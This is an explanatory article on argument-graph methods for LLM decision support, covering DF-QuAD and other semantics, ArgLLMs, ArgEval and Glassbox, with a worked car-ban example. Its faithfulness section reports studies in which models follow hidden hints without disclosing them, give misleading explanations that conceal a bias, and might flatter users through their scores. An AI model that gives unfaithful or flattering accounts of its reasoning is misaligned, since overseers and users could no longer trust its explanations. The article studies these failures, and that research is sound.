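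Base scores change the first two principles. Under the Euler-based semantics, A finishes at 0.750 despite having an attacker, while B, which has none, finishes at 0.6. The weighted principles therefore compare arguments that start with equal base scores. Stability replaces maximality, so an argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score. This helps an auditor, since B no longer gets the maximum score just because the model didn't generate an objection. However, B's strength now depends entirely on whoever chose its base score of 0.6.

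All three formulas satisfy stability and the weighted forms of anonymity and independence. To choose among them, researchers need more demanding principles, which are more controversial.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim want to prevent what they call a big jump, where a single supporter makes a weak argument very strong. In their example, someone argues that one Italian restaurant must be good because another one is. This argument is weak, with a base score of perhaps 0.1. Learning that both restaurants use the same products helps only a little, because they may have different chefs. Yet DF-QuAD raises an argument from 0.1 to 0.991 if it has one supporter of strength 0.99. Amgoud and Ben-Naim's Euler-based formula, with e as the base, raises it only to 0.22. Under their inertia principle, a new supporter may close at most half the gap between an argument's strength and 1. Their formula satisfies all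 thirteen principles in the 2018 article, while DF-QuAD fails several, including inertia.

Potyka raises the opposite worry, that a semantics can change an argument's score too little. In his example, an argument and its attackers all have base scores of 0.9. Under the Euler-based semantics, one attacker reduces the argument's score to 0.862, and a hundred reduce it only to 0.811. Under Quadratic Energy, the results are 0.498 and 0.001. He calls a semantics "open-minded" if enough evidence can bring an argument arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, and the Euler-based one is not. It also treats support and attack unequally. A supporter of strength 0.8 raises an argument from 0.5 to 0.65, but an equally strong attacker lowers it only to 0.39. Under DF-QuAD and Quadratic Energy, the two changes are the same size.

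Each side's examples are persuasive because the reader knows the content of the arguments. Proof that a bird is a penguin destroys the argument that it flies because it is a bird, whereas better ingredients don't repair a bad analogy. Amgoud and Ben-Naim use the penguin example and accept that total defeat is sometimes right. They choose caution because the formula's only inputs are numbers and arrows, which can't distinguish the two cases. In the car ban example, DF-QuAD's large reduction in A might be justified if B compares closely matched cities, but the Euler-based result would fit a loose comparison better. Principles can rule out some bad formulas, but a program that uses one formula for every argument will sometimes apply the wrong one.

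### Which arguments decided it, and what would change it

Readers can do this arithmetic themselves with four arguments, but with larger graphs they need tools that pick out the arguments worth checking. Yin and colleagues describe several such tools, which measure different things.

One method calculates each argument's gradient, the rate at which the verdict's score changes as that argument's base score changes. For C under DF-QuAD, the gradients are 0.5 for S, 0.4 for B and −0.2 for A, so raising B's base score by 0.1 would raise C's score by 0.04. A is the only direct objection to the ban, but it has the smallest effect because B cancels 60% of any increase in A's base score.

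Another method gives credit to links rather than arguments. It uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint result among contributors, from game theory. The method starts with no links, so C has its base score of 0.5. It then adds the three links one at a time, records how much each changes C, and averages each link's changes over all six possible orders. The link from S gets +0.35, the link from A gets −0.28 and the link from B gets +0.12. These add up to 0.19, the total change in C from 0.5 to 0.69.

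Gradients and Shapley values rank A and B in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct. Gradients show where a small correction would change the result most, so they help an auditor decide which score to check first. Shapley values explain how the result came about. A screen that labels either measure "importance" without naming the method could mislead people.

Counterfactual methods look for changes to base scores that would reverse a decision. The Euler-based verdict against closing the centre would be reversed by raising S from 0.7 to 0.75 or lowering A from 0.8 to 0.75, but not by any change to B. Few people could justify choosing 0.7 over 0.75, and Freedman and colleagues expect that people would give the same argument widely differing scores. A verdict that depends on a difference of 0.05 therefore deserves little confidence, even if the calculation is exact.

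The smallest change that reverses the verdict is raising C's own base score from 0.5 to 0.51, with no change to any of the reasons. The starting value of 0.5 is supposed to be neutral, so a program searching for the smallest change should probably leave it fixed. Otherwise, it may let users get the answer they want by assuming it.

Yin and colleagues instead give each link a weight from 0 to 1 and multiply an attacker's or supporter's strength by it. The base score then expresses how strongly someone believes an argument, and the link weight expresses how relevant they think it is. This helps with disagreements about values. Suppose a shopkeeper accepts all four base scores but thinks clean air should count for much less, and gives the link from S to C a weight of 0.4. Under DF-QuAD, S then contributes 0.28 against A's 0.32, and C falls to 0.48. A cyclist who keeps that link at 1 but gives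 the link from A to C a weight of 0.5 gets a score of 0.77 for C. The graph shows that they disagree about how much the arguments about pollution and trade should count, not about whether to believe them.

Yin and colleagues also provide an algorithm that starts with the strength a user wants for the main claim and adjusts the link weights step by step until the graph produces it. It worked well on artificial graphs built to resemble recommendation systems and neural networks. The user's preference is a sensible target for a film recommendation, but for the car ban, the same algorithm could supply weights that justify whatever the user already believed. Someone would still have to check whether those weights are reasonable.

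## How do AI systems build answers as argument graphs?

The earlier calculations started from a finished graph. In the systems below, a language model usually writes the arguments, decides which arguments attack or support others, and gives them base scores. Some systems then use a fixed rule to compute the answer from the graph. In others, the model answers the question directly, and the graph appears beside the answer as an account of the model's reasons.

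Whether the graph computes the answer or only accompanies it matters most when a user disagrees and changes a score. If the graph computes the answer, the formula uses the changed score to produce a new one. Otherwise, the model has to read the change and write a reply, which may not follow from it.

### Computing the answer from the graph

Argumentative LLMs, or ArgLLMs, compute their answers (LLM is short for large language model). Freedman and colleagues built them to judge whether a claim is true, in four steps:

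1. Generate arguments. The program asks a language model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The model may decline if it has no convincing argument to offer. At depth 1, the graph stops there, with three arguments including the claim. At depth 2, the program also asks for a supporter and an attacker of each of the two new arguments, which makes seven.
2. Assign base scores. In a separate prompt, the model rates each argument from 0% to 100% for accuracy and for how well it supports or refutes its target. The claim itself either starts at a neutral 0.5 or gets a score from the model too.
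3. Apply the semantics. DF-QuAD, the first of the three formulas in the previous section, combines the scores. This step is arithmetic and involves no language model.
4. Compare the claim's final strength with 0.5. The program labels the claim true if the strength is higher and false otherwise.

A depth-2 graph for the car ban would contain C, S, A and B, plus one argument supporting S, one attacking S and one supporting A. The original prompts are designed to produce arguments about whether a claim is true, so they would need some rewording for a recommendation like "the city should close its centre".

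Freedman and colleagues illustrate the method with the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The language model labeled the claim false, both when asked directly and after writing out its reasoning. As an ArgLLM, it generated a supporting argument with a score of 0.85 (the works were controversial) and an attacking argument with a score of 0.70 (precise records were unavailable). The claim's final score was 0.75, so the ArgLLM labeled it true.

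The two arguments alone don't account for the final strength of 0.75, because under DF-QuAD they would raise a claim from 0.5 to only 0.575. The claim must have started at about 0.71, and from there the attacker would have had to be stronger than the supporter by about 0.29 to change the label. When the model sets this base score, its overall opinion of the claim enters the calculation as a number without reasons. An auditor should therefore look at the base score before reading the arguments.

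### What the contestability properties guarantee

A user can contest an ArgLLM's answer by changing a base score or adding an argument. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the program wrongly labelled a claim false because an attacking argument that contained a fallacy had a score of 0.9. Lowering the score to 0.5 changed the label to "true".

Freedman and colleagues define two properties that make such edits predictable. Both depend on whether an argument is *pro* or *con*. An argument is pro if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and con if the number is odd. In the car ban graph, S is pro (no attacks), A is con (one attack) and B is pro (two attacks).

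*Base score contestability* concerns an edit that raises the base score of one argument x and changes nothing else. If σ(C) is the claim's strength before the edit and σ′(C) its strength afterwards, then

x is pro ⇒ σ′(C) ≥ σ(C),
x is con ⇒ σ′(C) ≤ σ(C).

*Argument relation contestability* makes the same requirement when a user adds x as a new argument. DF-QuAD satisfies both properties.

A shopkeeper who lowers B's score can therefore be sure that this hasn't helped the case for the ban, which an ordinary chatbot can't guarantee. But the inequalities allow the claim's strength to stay the same, as it can when an attacker already has a strength of 1. Quadratic Energy satisfies a stricter version, in which the strength must change, at least when no score is exactly 0 or 1. Neither version guarantees a change large enough to reverse the verdict.

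The guarantee also applies to the links as recorded, whether or not they are correct. If the model had wrongly recorded B as supporting A, B would count as con, and a resident who raised B's score to help the ban without checking the link would lower the ban's score instead. Another limitation is that ArgLLMs use trees, in which each argument has only one path to the claim. A fact that bears on both pollution and trade has to appear twice, and a user who corrects one copy must remember to correct the other.

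### The cost in accuracy

Freedman and colleagues compared ArgLLMs with direct answers and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its working before answering. They used three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires combining several facts, and MedClaim comes from medical exams. The table gives the percentage correct for their two strongest models, with ArgLLMs using graphs of depth 1.

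| Test and model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | Graph, model scores the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 78 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 77 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | 74 | 72 | 62 | 71 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 85 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

These models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest, but the gap between the last two columns is still worth noticing. ArgLLMs roughly matched ordinary prompting when the calculation included the model's own rating of the claim, and did clearly worse when it used only the arguments.

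A newer paper, *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (November 2026), tests the computed verdict more directly. One group of tests kept the graph fixed and varied only how the system reached its decision. Answers computed with a gradual semantics were right 78.4% of the time, compared with 75.1% when a model read the same graph and scores and then chose an answer itself, and 73.9% when a model judged from text. A variant that used grounded acceptance reached 75.4%. The gradual semantics helped most where the model's direct answer was close to 50/50.

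There is some evidence that the calculation adds accuracy beyond what the graph contributes, though only about three percentage points. These numbers don't measure whether it also helps a person find a mistake.

### More arguments, more models

ArgLLM-App, a web tool that Dejl and colleagues released in 2026, lets people use ArgLLMs on any yes-or-no question. In the published example, the claim is that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030. Each argument has a confidence slider and buttons for adding a supporter or attacker. Users can also type an objection into the chat, and the program turns it into an argument and attaches it to the graph. They can also upload documents for the model to draw on.

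The program generates graphs of only depth 1 or 2 to avoid overloading users, but it lets them request up to four attackers and four supporters for every argument. At that maximum, a graph of depth 2 could contain 73 arguments: the claim, eight arguments about it and 64 about those. Few people would check them all, so limiting the depth does little to prevent overload unless users also request fewer attackers and supporters.

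A related group (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tried to make the arguments more reliable by drawing them from several models. In *MArgE*, three small models each built a tree for the same claim, with up to three arguments at each point. The program merged the trees, a separate model (GPT-4o mini) scored the arguments, and DF-QuAD produced the verdict. The scorer can give low scores to arguments that another model made up. In one example, it gave two dubious arguments scores of 0.05, which left them with almost no influence.

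With the claim's score set to a neutral 0.5 and graphs of depth 1, MArgE was 71.5% accurate on TruthfulClaim, 69.5% on StrategyClaim and 58.0% on MedClaim. Letting GPT-4o mini score the claim as well raised accuracy by about 13 points on average. The best results were then 83.7%, 80.4% and 73.3%, compared with 80.2%, 79.4% and 76.0% for GPT-4o mini answering alone. Most of the system's accuracy therefore seems to come from GPT-4o mini's score for the claim, with the merged arguments raising or lowering it modestly.

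Merging also creates a problem for auditors, because three models will often make the same point in different words, and DF-QuAD counts each version as further evidence. If S appeared twice in the car ban graph, each time with a score of 0.7, the combined support would rise to 0.91 and C would finish at 0.795 instead of 0.69. The score would rise even though the second copy adds no new information about pollution. Ng and colleagues tested an option that combines arguments with similar meanings. It lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, which is probably a small enough loss for an auditor to accept.

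### Corrections that carry over to other cases

When a user corrects an ArgLLM, the correction applies only to that answer, so the same mistake may recur when someone asks a similar question. Dejl, Williams and Toni address this with a system called ArgEval, which they tested on treatment choices for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour (*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, 2026).

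ArgEval uses a language model to build one general QBAF for each treatment from clinical guidelines, before any patient's case arrives. Every argument has a condition, such as a particular tumour location or level of physical function. When a case arrives, a model extracts the patient's details, the program removes the arguments whose conditions don't hold, and DF-QuAD scores the rest. Since every case uses the same general graphs, correcting an argument for one patient affects every later patient to whom the corrected argument applies.

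The test set had 360 patient descriptions and nine treatments. The correct labels came from rules that an oncologist had helped to write and had reviewed. Dejl and colleagues took a version of ArgEval that matched 80% of the labels and looked at one case it had got wrong, an elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus. The system had ranked surgery and a high dose of radiotherapy too highly. They made two changes:

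- For radiotherapy, the graph already contained the right objection, that a lower dose usually suits elderly patients, but four supporting arguments outweighed it. They raised the scores of the attackers and lowered those of the supporters until the treatment fell just below 0.5.
- For surgery, the graph had the right contraindications, but the model hadn't recognised that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus. They rewrote the descriptions of two patient details so that it would.

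Across the full dataset, the share of matching labels rose from 80% to 88%. This is good evidence that corrections can carry over, although it comes from a single case study. It also brought the system only level with the same language model answering directly, which matched 87.8% of labels. (ArgEval did rank the treatments slightly better, and used far less computing.)

Rewriting the descriptions fixed an identifiable error about anatomy. Adjusting the radiotherapy scores until the desired answer came out is harder to defend, because a different set of numbers might have worked equally well on that patient and worse on others. Dejl and colleagues report only the combined effect, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed. Bad corrections would spread the same way as good ones, so if several cities shared one graph about closing their centres to cars, somebody would have to decide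 whose edits to accept.

ArgEval also shows that letting a model score the main claim can reduce accuracy. In all eight comparisons, accuracy was lower when the model gave each treatment its own base score instead of 0.5, once falling from 69% to 44%. Dejl and colleagues suggest this happens because a treatment can deserve a high score in general and still be wrong for a particular patient.

Base scores can also represent things other than confidence. In *Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation*, Vasileiou and Derendiaeva (2026) built QBAFs from four countries' disaster policy documents to show where official commitments to public participation conflict with top-down management. Each argument's base score is the average of five measures, one of which gives 1.0 to arguments with strong modal verbs such as "must" and 0.5 to those with weak ones. That makes sense for studying how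 officials write, but a reader who took the scores as a measure of evidence would be treating confident wording as support for a claim.

### A graph beside the answer

In some systems, the language model produces the answer, and the simplest approach is to convert the finished text into a graph. Cakar and Kristensson (2025), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, do this so that readers can verify each step. They also add known facts to the graph as attackers of any argument that contradicts those facts. Their method scored 0.81 out of 1 at classifying the relations between statements in a collection of short argumentative texts. It gets some relations wrong, so readers have to check some of them as well as the reasoning.

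Glassbox, the chat system from November 2026, has the model write its map as part of the reply. Nowak and colleagues provide four types:

- Propositional maps link logical formulas by named rules of inference.
- Toulmin maps show a claim with its grounds, warrant, backing and rebuttal.
- QBAFs show attacks and supports, with a confidence for each argument.
- Bayesian maps start from prior probabilities and derive others from them.

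An automatic mode picks a map type for each question, or no map, and gives a reason. A separate program calculates the strengths in QBAFs and Bayesian maps. Nowak and colleagues don't describe a cut-off for turning those strengths into an answer, such as the 0.5 used in an ArgLLM.

Before the user sees a map, other language models judge it. At the medium setting, three judges vote on its syntax, validity, readability, completeness and calibration, and on whether it presents contrasting considerations. If most of them reject it, the original model must repair it using their comments, up to twice. If every repair fails, Glassbox displays the last version anyway. The user can read all the votes and comments. Nobody has compared the judges' verdicts with human judgments, so a map that passed may still contain errors that a careful reader would catch.

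Users can edit QBAFs and Bayesian maps by changing a confidence or prior, or by adding or removing an argument. The program recalculates the map immediately. When users submit their edits, the model receives a list of them with the new values and is instructed to either adopt the edits or justify keeping its original map.

### From 40% to 52% to 63%

Nowak and colleagues demonstrate this with a researcher who asks whether to accept a fourth paper-review request in one month. Automatic mode chooses a QBAF because the researcher has to weigh the workload and the career benefits against the time available.

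Two of the three judges reject the first draft of the map. Its two supporting arguments aren't linked to the claim, so only the attacks affect the result. The model repairs the map, and two of the three judges accept the new version. The claim that the researcher should take on the review then gets 40%.

The researcher disagrees with the 0.60 confidence given to the argument about how much capacity they have, and raises it to 0.90. This raises the claim to 52%. They then submit the edit with a note. The model adopts the edit and also drops an attack about other commitments, because the note addresses it. In the new map, the claim is at 63%.

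The claim rose from 40% to 63% in two steps, which Nowak and colleagues describe together as correcting one assumption. The first step, to 52%, was a calculation that anyone with the same map could repeat. In the second, a model read a note and wrote a new map, which raised the claim to 63%. That change looks reasonable here because the note gave grounds for removing the attack, but no contestability property covers it. A model that tends to agree with its users might have removed the attack after a much weaker note.

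One advantage of having the model respond is that Glassbox can return an objection when a user changes a score. In ArgLLM-App, a user can set every slider to suit their own view and get a result with no objection. The example is an easy one for the user, who knows their own schedule better than any model does. A resident who changes the score for "trade in comparable cities did not fall" is usually less able to judge it, and an explanation of why the model kept the original score could help them more than an immediate recalculation.

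### What the maps did to accuracy

To see whether writing a map makes the answer worse, Nowak and colleagues compared each type with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. They ran two current models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, on three tests. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short passage. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert-level academic questions, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

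| Model and test | Chain of thought | Propositional | Toulmin | QBAF | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, HellaSwag | 90.0 | 88.0 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 86.5 |
| DeepSeek, HLE | 20.2 | 18.3 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek, StrategyQA | 84.6 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 85.5 |
| Claude, HellaSwag | 85.8 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| Claude, HLE | 25.6 | 26.5 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 28.6 |
| Claude, StrategyQA | 84.6 | 84.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 84.3 |

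Maps did better than chain of thought in 10 of the 24 comparisons, worse in 12 and the same in 2. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest losses were DeepSeek's on StrategyQA, where QBAFs and Toulmin maps each lowered accuracy by about 5 points, or roughly 35 more wrong answers on 682 questions.

The loss may occur because these questions need a chain of facts, each leading to the next, while a QBAF or Toulmin map encourages the model to collect considerations around a claim. DeepSeek lost almost nothing on the same questions with propositional maps and gained slightly with Bayesian ones, both of which represent derivations. If this explanation is right, the loss might be smaller on a question like the car ban, which consists largely of considerations for and against. But this is speculation, and Claude's results show the same pattern only faintly.

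Nowak and colleagues switched the judges off for this experiment to isolate the effect of the maps. The figures therefore don't show how accurate Glassbox is in normal use, with judges and repairs.

### Have people tested these systems?

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a study of people using ArgLLMs, ArgLLM-App, MArgE, ArgEval or Glassbox. Their developers measured accuracy on questions with known answers and, for ArgLLMs, proved formal properties. The ArgLLM-App paper is a short demonstration with no user study, and the papers on the other four leave human evaluation to future work. The examples of successful corrections come from the developers, who know how the formula works and, in the ArgLLM and ArgEval examples, already knew the right answer.

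It is therefore unknown whether an ordinary user would have noticed the fallacy in the attacking argument, or thought to lower its score to 0.5 rather than 0.8. Vasileiou and colleagues also ask whether inspecting and correcting a graph might take longer than working the problem out without one, which it easily could for a graph of 73 arguments.

Some studies have tested related systems with people. The experiment by Wang and colleagues tested argument maps without a computed verdict. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that lets a person and a language model build a Toulmin graph together from a set of documents. The model can propose changes, but nothing enters the working argument until the person accepts it. Four professionals tried the tool, from consulting, product development, law and immunology. That is enough people to reveal design problems, but too few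 to show that the tool helps people catch more errors.

Those four separated the role a piece of evidence plays in an argument from how much weight it deserves, which they based on its authority, credibility, recency and context. A QBAF combines all these factors into one base score. A lawyer who distrusts a source because it is old and an immunologist who distrusts it because the sample was small would both lower the same score, and the graph would not record why.

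## Does the graph show the reasoning that produced the answer?

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. A good explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, a model could write an excellent argument map about the car ban that had no influence on its recommendation. Someone who corrected that map would not be correcting the reasoning behind the recommendation.

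### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a note that a professor favours option B, and looking at cases where the hint changes the model's answer. If the model's reasoning in those cases never mentions the hint, it omits something that determined the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the earlier results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that hints could sway a model's answer without being mentioned in its written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 498 questions. Their acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same responses produced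 overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Many current models write a long "thinking" text before the answer that users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion study, searched both texts for words connected with the hint, such as "professor". In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint, only the thinking text mentioned the hint, and in 11.8% neither text did. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgement rate in *Lie to Me*, but in 92.5% of its cases in the companion study, only the thinking text mentioned the hint. An argument map that a model writes as part of its visible answer could easily have the same omissions.

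There is also evidence that explanations are informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps five other language models predict the first model's answer to a similar question. Explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, eliminated 11–37% of the predicting models' errors. But 5–15% of explanations misled all five.

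GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation for a value judgment. It had to choose between letting a car drive on, killing four men, and making it swerve, killing four women. It let the car drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. A graph of the first answer would probably have included the principle, and a reader could have debated it without learning that the victims' sex affected the choice.

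### When the graph computes the verdict

Dejl and colleagues describe explanations drawn from QBAFs as "faithful by construction". Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, similarly call explanations "by definition faithful" when the underlying model is itself an argumentation framework. Whether this is right depends on which step the explanation is meant to explain:

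```
question --language model--> arguments, links, scores --formula--> verdict
```

The claim holds for the second arrow. If DF-QuAD assigns a strength of 0.69 to C, the argument for closing the centre, that number depends only on the arguments, links and base scores. No hidden preference can affect the step from scores to verdict, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

The first arrow is as opaque as any other use of a language model. Suppose a resident mentions being a keen cyclist, and this leads the model to score S, the argument about pollution, at 0.9 instead of 0.7. C then rises to 0.79. The graph correctly shows that the higher score for S raised the verdict, but not that the model raised the score to please the resident. The choice of arguments can hide bias in the same way. A model could favour the ban from the start and write weak objections to it, and the formula would still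 compute the verdict correctly from those arguments.

A computed graph faithfully shows how the scores became a verdict, but not necessarily why the model wrote the arguments or chose the scores. It still gives an auditor more than ordinary prose does, because any bias in the model can affect the verdict only through arguments, links or scores that the auditor can inspect.

### When the graph accompanies the answer

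If the model states its own answer beside a graph, even the last step, from graph to answer, may be unfaithful. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Breaking the Chain* with 12 open-weight models and four tasks in which an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, fully determines the correct answer. In a chemistry grading task, for example, the model marks each item in a rubric true or false and then gives a total score. The researchers changed some of the items and asked the model for the score again.

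On a fact-checking task, the models' verdicts agreed with their own checklists about 72% of the time, but agreed both before and after an edit to the checklist only about 49% of the time. The average gap between these two rates was 18–23 points on three of the four tasks. Larger models didn't always do better. The largest, with 235 billion parameters, wrote out the steps of short computer programs and then predicted their output. Its predictions matched its own steps 74% of the time, but matched both before and after an edit to the steps only 16% of the time, perhaps because it could work out the output directly from the program. When an external tool derived the answer from the structure, such as the checklist, most of the mismatch disappeared. This is good evidence for letting a formula compute the verdict.

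In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme mismatch. They trained small models to solve arithmetic problems by writing a graph of the calculation and then stating an answer. In one test, they changed the meaning of the arithmetic signs in well-known school problems, so that "+" might mean "add the numbers, then subtract 2". Running Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right answer 44.29% of the time, but the model's stated answer was right only 0.20% of the time. In 42.0% of cases, it stated the answer to the original problem, which it had probably memorised. An auditor could have checked a graph and found sound reasoning for an answer that the model didn't give.

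On two other sets of arithmetic problems, however, training reduced the average gap in accuracy between graphs and stated answers to less than half a point. Even after training, the stated answer matched the graph both before and after an edit in fewer than half of cases.

Checklists and sums are simpler than arguments about a car ban, and most of the models in these experiments were small, so it is uncertain how often a current model's answer would depart from the argument map beside it. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that a Glassbox map shows the model's stated reasoning rather than its internal computation, and they plan to test whether changing the maps changes the answers.

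### Four faults in a well-formed graph

A program can check that a graph has valid links and scores between 0 and 1, and then apply the formula correctly, but the graph may still misrepresent the dispute. The table shows four such faults in the car ban example. The original base scores were 0.7 for S (pollution would fall), 0.8 for A (shops would lose customers), 0.6 for B (trade held up elsewhere) and 0.5 for C. All strengths come from DF-QuAD, and each fault moves C's strength to the other side of 0.5.

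| Fault | Example | C with the fault | C without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing argument | The model omits an objection about night-shift workers | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Wrong base scores | S, A and B have 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, but deserve 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Mislabelled link | B supports A instead of attacking it | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Double counting | A appears twice, and B attacks only one copy | 0.42 | 0.69 |

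### A missing argument

Suppose that the central hospital's night staff finish work after the last bus. A resident might object:

- **N:** Night-shift workers would have no way to get home.

If N attacks C and has a base score of 0.7, the combined attack on C rises from 0.32 to 1 − 0.68 × 0.3 = 0.796. This exceeds the support from S, so C falls to 0.45. Any score above about 0.56 for N would reverse the verdict. If the model omits N, the result is the same as if N had a strength of zero.

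Models may be especially likely to miss arguments like this. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 human essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five leading models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In their supporting arguments, people more often gave specific cases, while models more often made general, hedged points.

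Asking for variety helped, but a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct human arguments. Pooling all five models raised this to 73.9%. The pool contained 98.1% of the arguments that several people made, but only 67.8% of those that only one person made. A system that combines several models, such as MArgE, would probably still miss some unusual objections.

Kim and colleagues studied essays, each built around one main argument. A program that prompts for points on both sides might produce a wider range of arguments. Kim and colleagues also caution that a distinctive argument isn't necessarily a better one. But N matters to the council whether or not it is original, and a model with no information about the local bus timetable is unlikely to produce it.

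### A wrong base score

In the second row of the table, no score is wrong by more than 0.2. With the better scores, A ends at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, slightly above S at 0.5, and C falls to 0.48.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of getting base scores for ArgLLMs. The original ArgLLM method is to ask the model directly. The other three generate several responses and estimate confidence from how much the responses agree. Across 36 combinations of model, claims and settings, asking directly was either the most accurate method or not significantly worse than the best.

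The method used to score the arguments made a large difference. In one test, GPT-4o mini judged common misconceptions, with each claim starting at 0.5 and one argument on each side. Asking the model directly for argument scores gave 74.8% correct verdicts. The other two methods that worked with this model gave 61.0% and 51.2%, and guessing would have given about 50%. When the model also scored the claim, the figures rose to 81.6%, 78.0% and 72.2%. The claim's own score apparently made up for much of the harm from poor argument scores, so a system can be fairly accurate even if the scores beside its arguments are nearly worthless.

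These tests used small models and a single run of each experiment. They also measured whether the final verdict was right, not whether each argument had the right score, and two wrong scores can cancel out and still produce the right verdict.

Model-generated scores might also be higher for familiar arguments. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including reward models, which developers use to train language models towards human preferences. All six ranked essays with common arguments above essays with unusual ones in roughly 60–75% of debates. No one has shown that ArgLLM base scores have this bias, but if they do, a model might give N a low score even after a resident adds it.

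### A mislabelled link

B is the best evidence against the shopkeepers' worry, A. If the model records B as supporting A, A rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 instead of falling to 0.32, and C drops to 0.39.

The model might instead give B the right general role but the wrong target. If B supports C directly, A keeps its full strength of 0.8 and C ends at 0.54. The verdict is still above 0.5, but the graph wrongly shows lost trade as an unanswered problem.

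The most recent large test of labelling covers only part of this task. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a passage was for or against a given thesis. A model that labelled B as "for the ban" would be marked right even if it then attached B to C instead of A. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, was right 91.9% of the time on material from debate websites and 78.0% of the time on comments about eight controversial topics, where it could also answer that a sentence was not an argument. Models often missed implicit criticism, such as a sarcastic "The shops will love that." Newer models may do better.

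*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) examines links between arguments in debates. When researchers simply prompted a model to label the links, 17.75% of the attacks it found were on arguments by the same speaker, and 14.93% of the supports were for arguments by a different speaker. Some of these labels could be correct, since debaters sometimes concede a point, but many were probably errors. Using the probabilities that the model assigned to each label reduced the figures to 7.17% and 1.08%.

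This problem is greatest for systems that convert finished text into a graph. An ArgLLM prompts the model for a supporting or attacking argument, so the label is set before the model writes the argument. The model may still write an argument that doesn't fit its label.

### The same point twice

DF-QuAD counts a reworded point as further evidence, as the duplicated pollution argument showed. Suppose the model restates A as "city-centre businesses would see fewer visitors", with the same score of 0.8. If B attacks both versions, C falls from 0.69 to 0.58.

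But the model may attach B only to the original. The second version then keeps its full strength of 0.8, and C falls to 0.42. The worry about trade still counts against C, even though B answers it. Grounded semantics has the same weakness, because the unanswered copy defeats C. But it does avoid the simpler form of double counting, since if B attacks both copies, the verdict is the same as with one.

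No one appears to have measured how often a single graph contains the same point twice. The closest evidence is from Kim and colleagues, who found that among essays sharing a main argument, only 9.1% of the models' supporting arguments were unique, compared with 41.0% of the human writers'. This supports the earlier concern about combining several models' arguments, but it doesn't measure repetition within one model's graph.

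### Which faults can readers correct, and which can they see?

Defenders of explicit graphs can reply that prose has all these faults too, and that readers can at least correct them in a graph. A reader can add N, change a score, redirect B or delete the second version of A, and the formula will calculate the effect.

This is a strong argument for graphs that compute the verdict, if the tool allows the necessary edits. To reverse a link in Glassbox, a user would have to remove the argument and add it again. Mirsky and colleagues recommend letting users correct relations as well as premises.

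The argument is weaker when the model gives its own answer alongside the graph. Somov and colleagues found that models generally followed edits that introduced an error into a correct structure more often than edits that repaired a faulty one. Correcting the graph may therefore leave a wrong answer unchanged.

A reader also has to notice a fault before correcting it, and some of the four faults are easier to notice than others. Mislabelled links are the easiest to detect from the graph alone, because it shows both sentences and the arrow between them. If the graph marks "Trade in comparable cities did not fall" as support for "Shops would lose customers", a reader has enough information to see the mistake. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do notice such errors.

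Readers can often detect double counting too, by comparing the sentences, but this is harder when the arguments overlap without being identical. "Closure would cut air pollution" and "Fewer children would have asthma attacks" sound like separate benefits, but the second may follow entirely from the first. Two reports about trade may also rely on the same survey, and readers can't tell this from the graph unless it includes sources.

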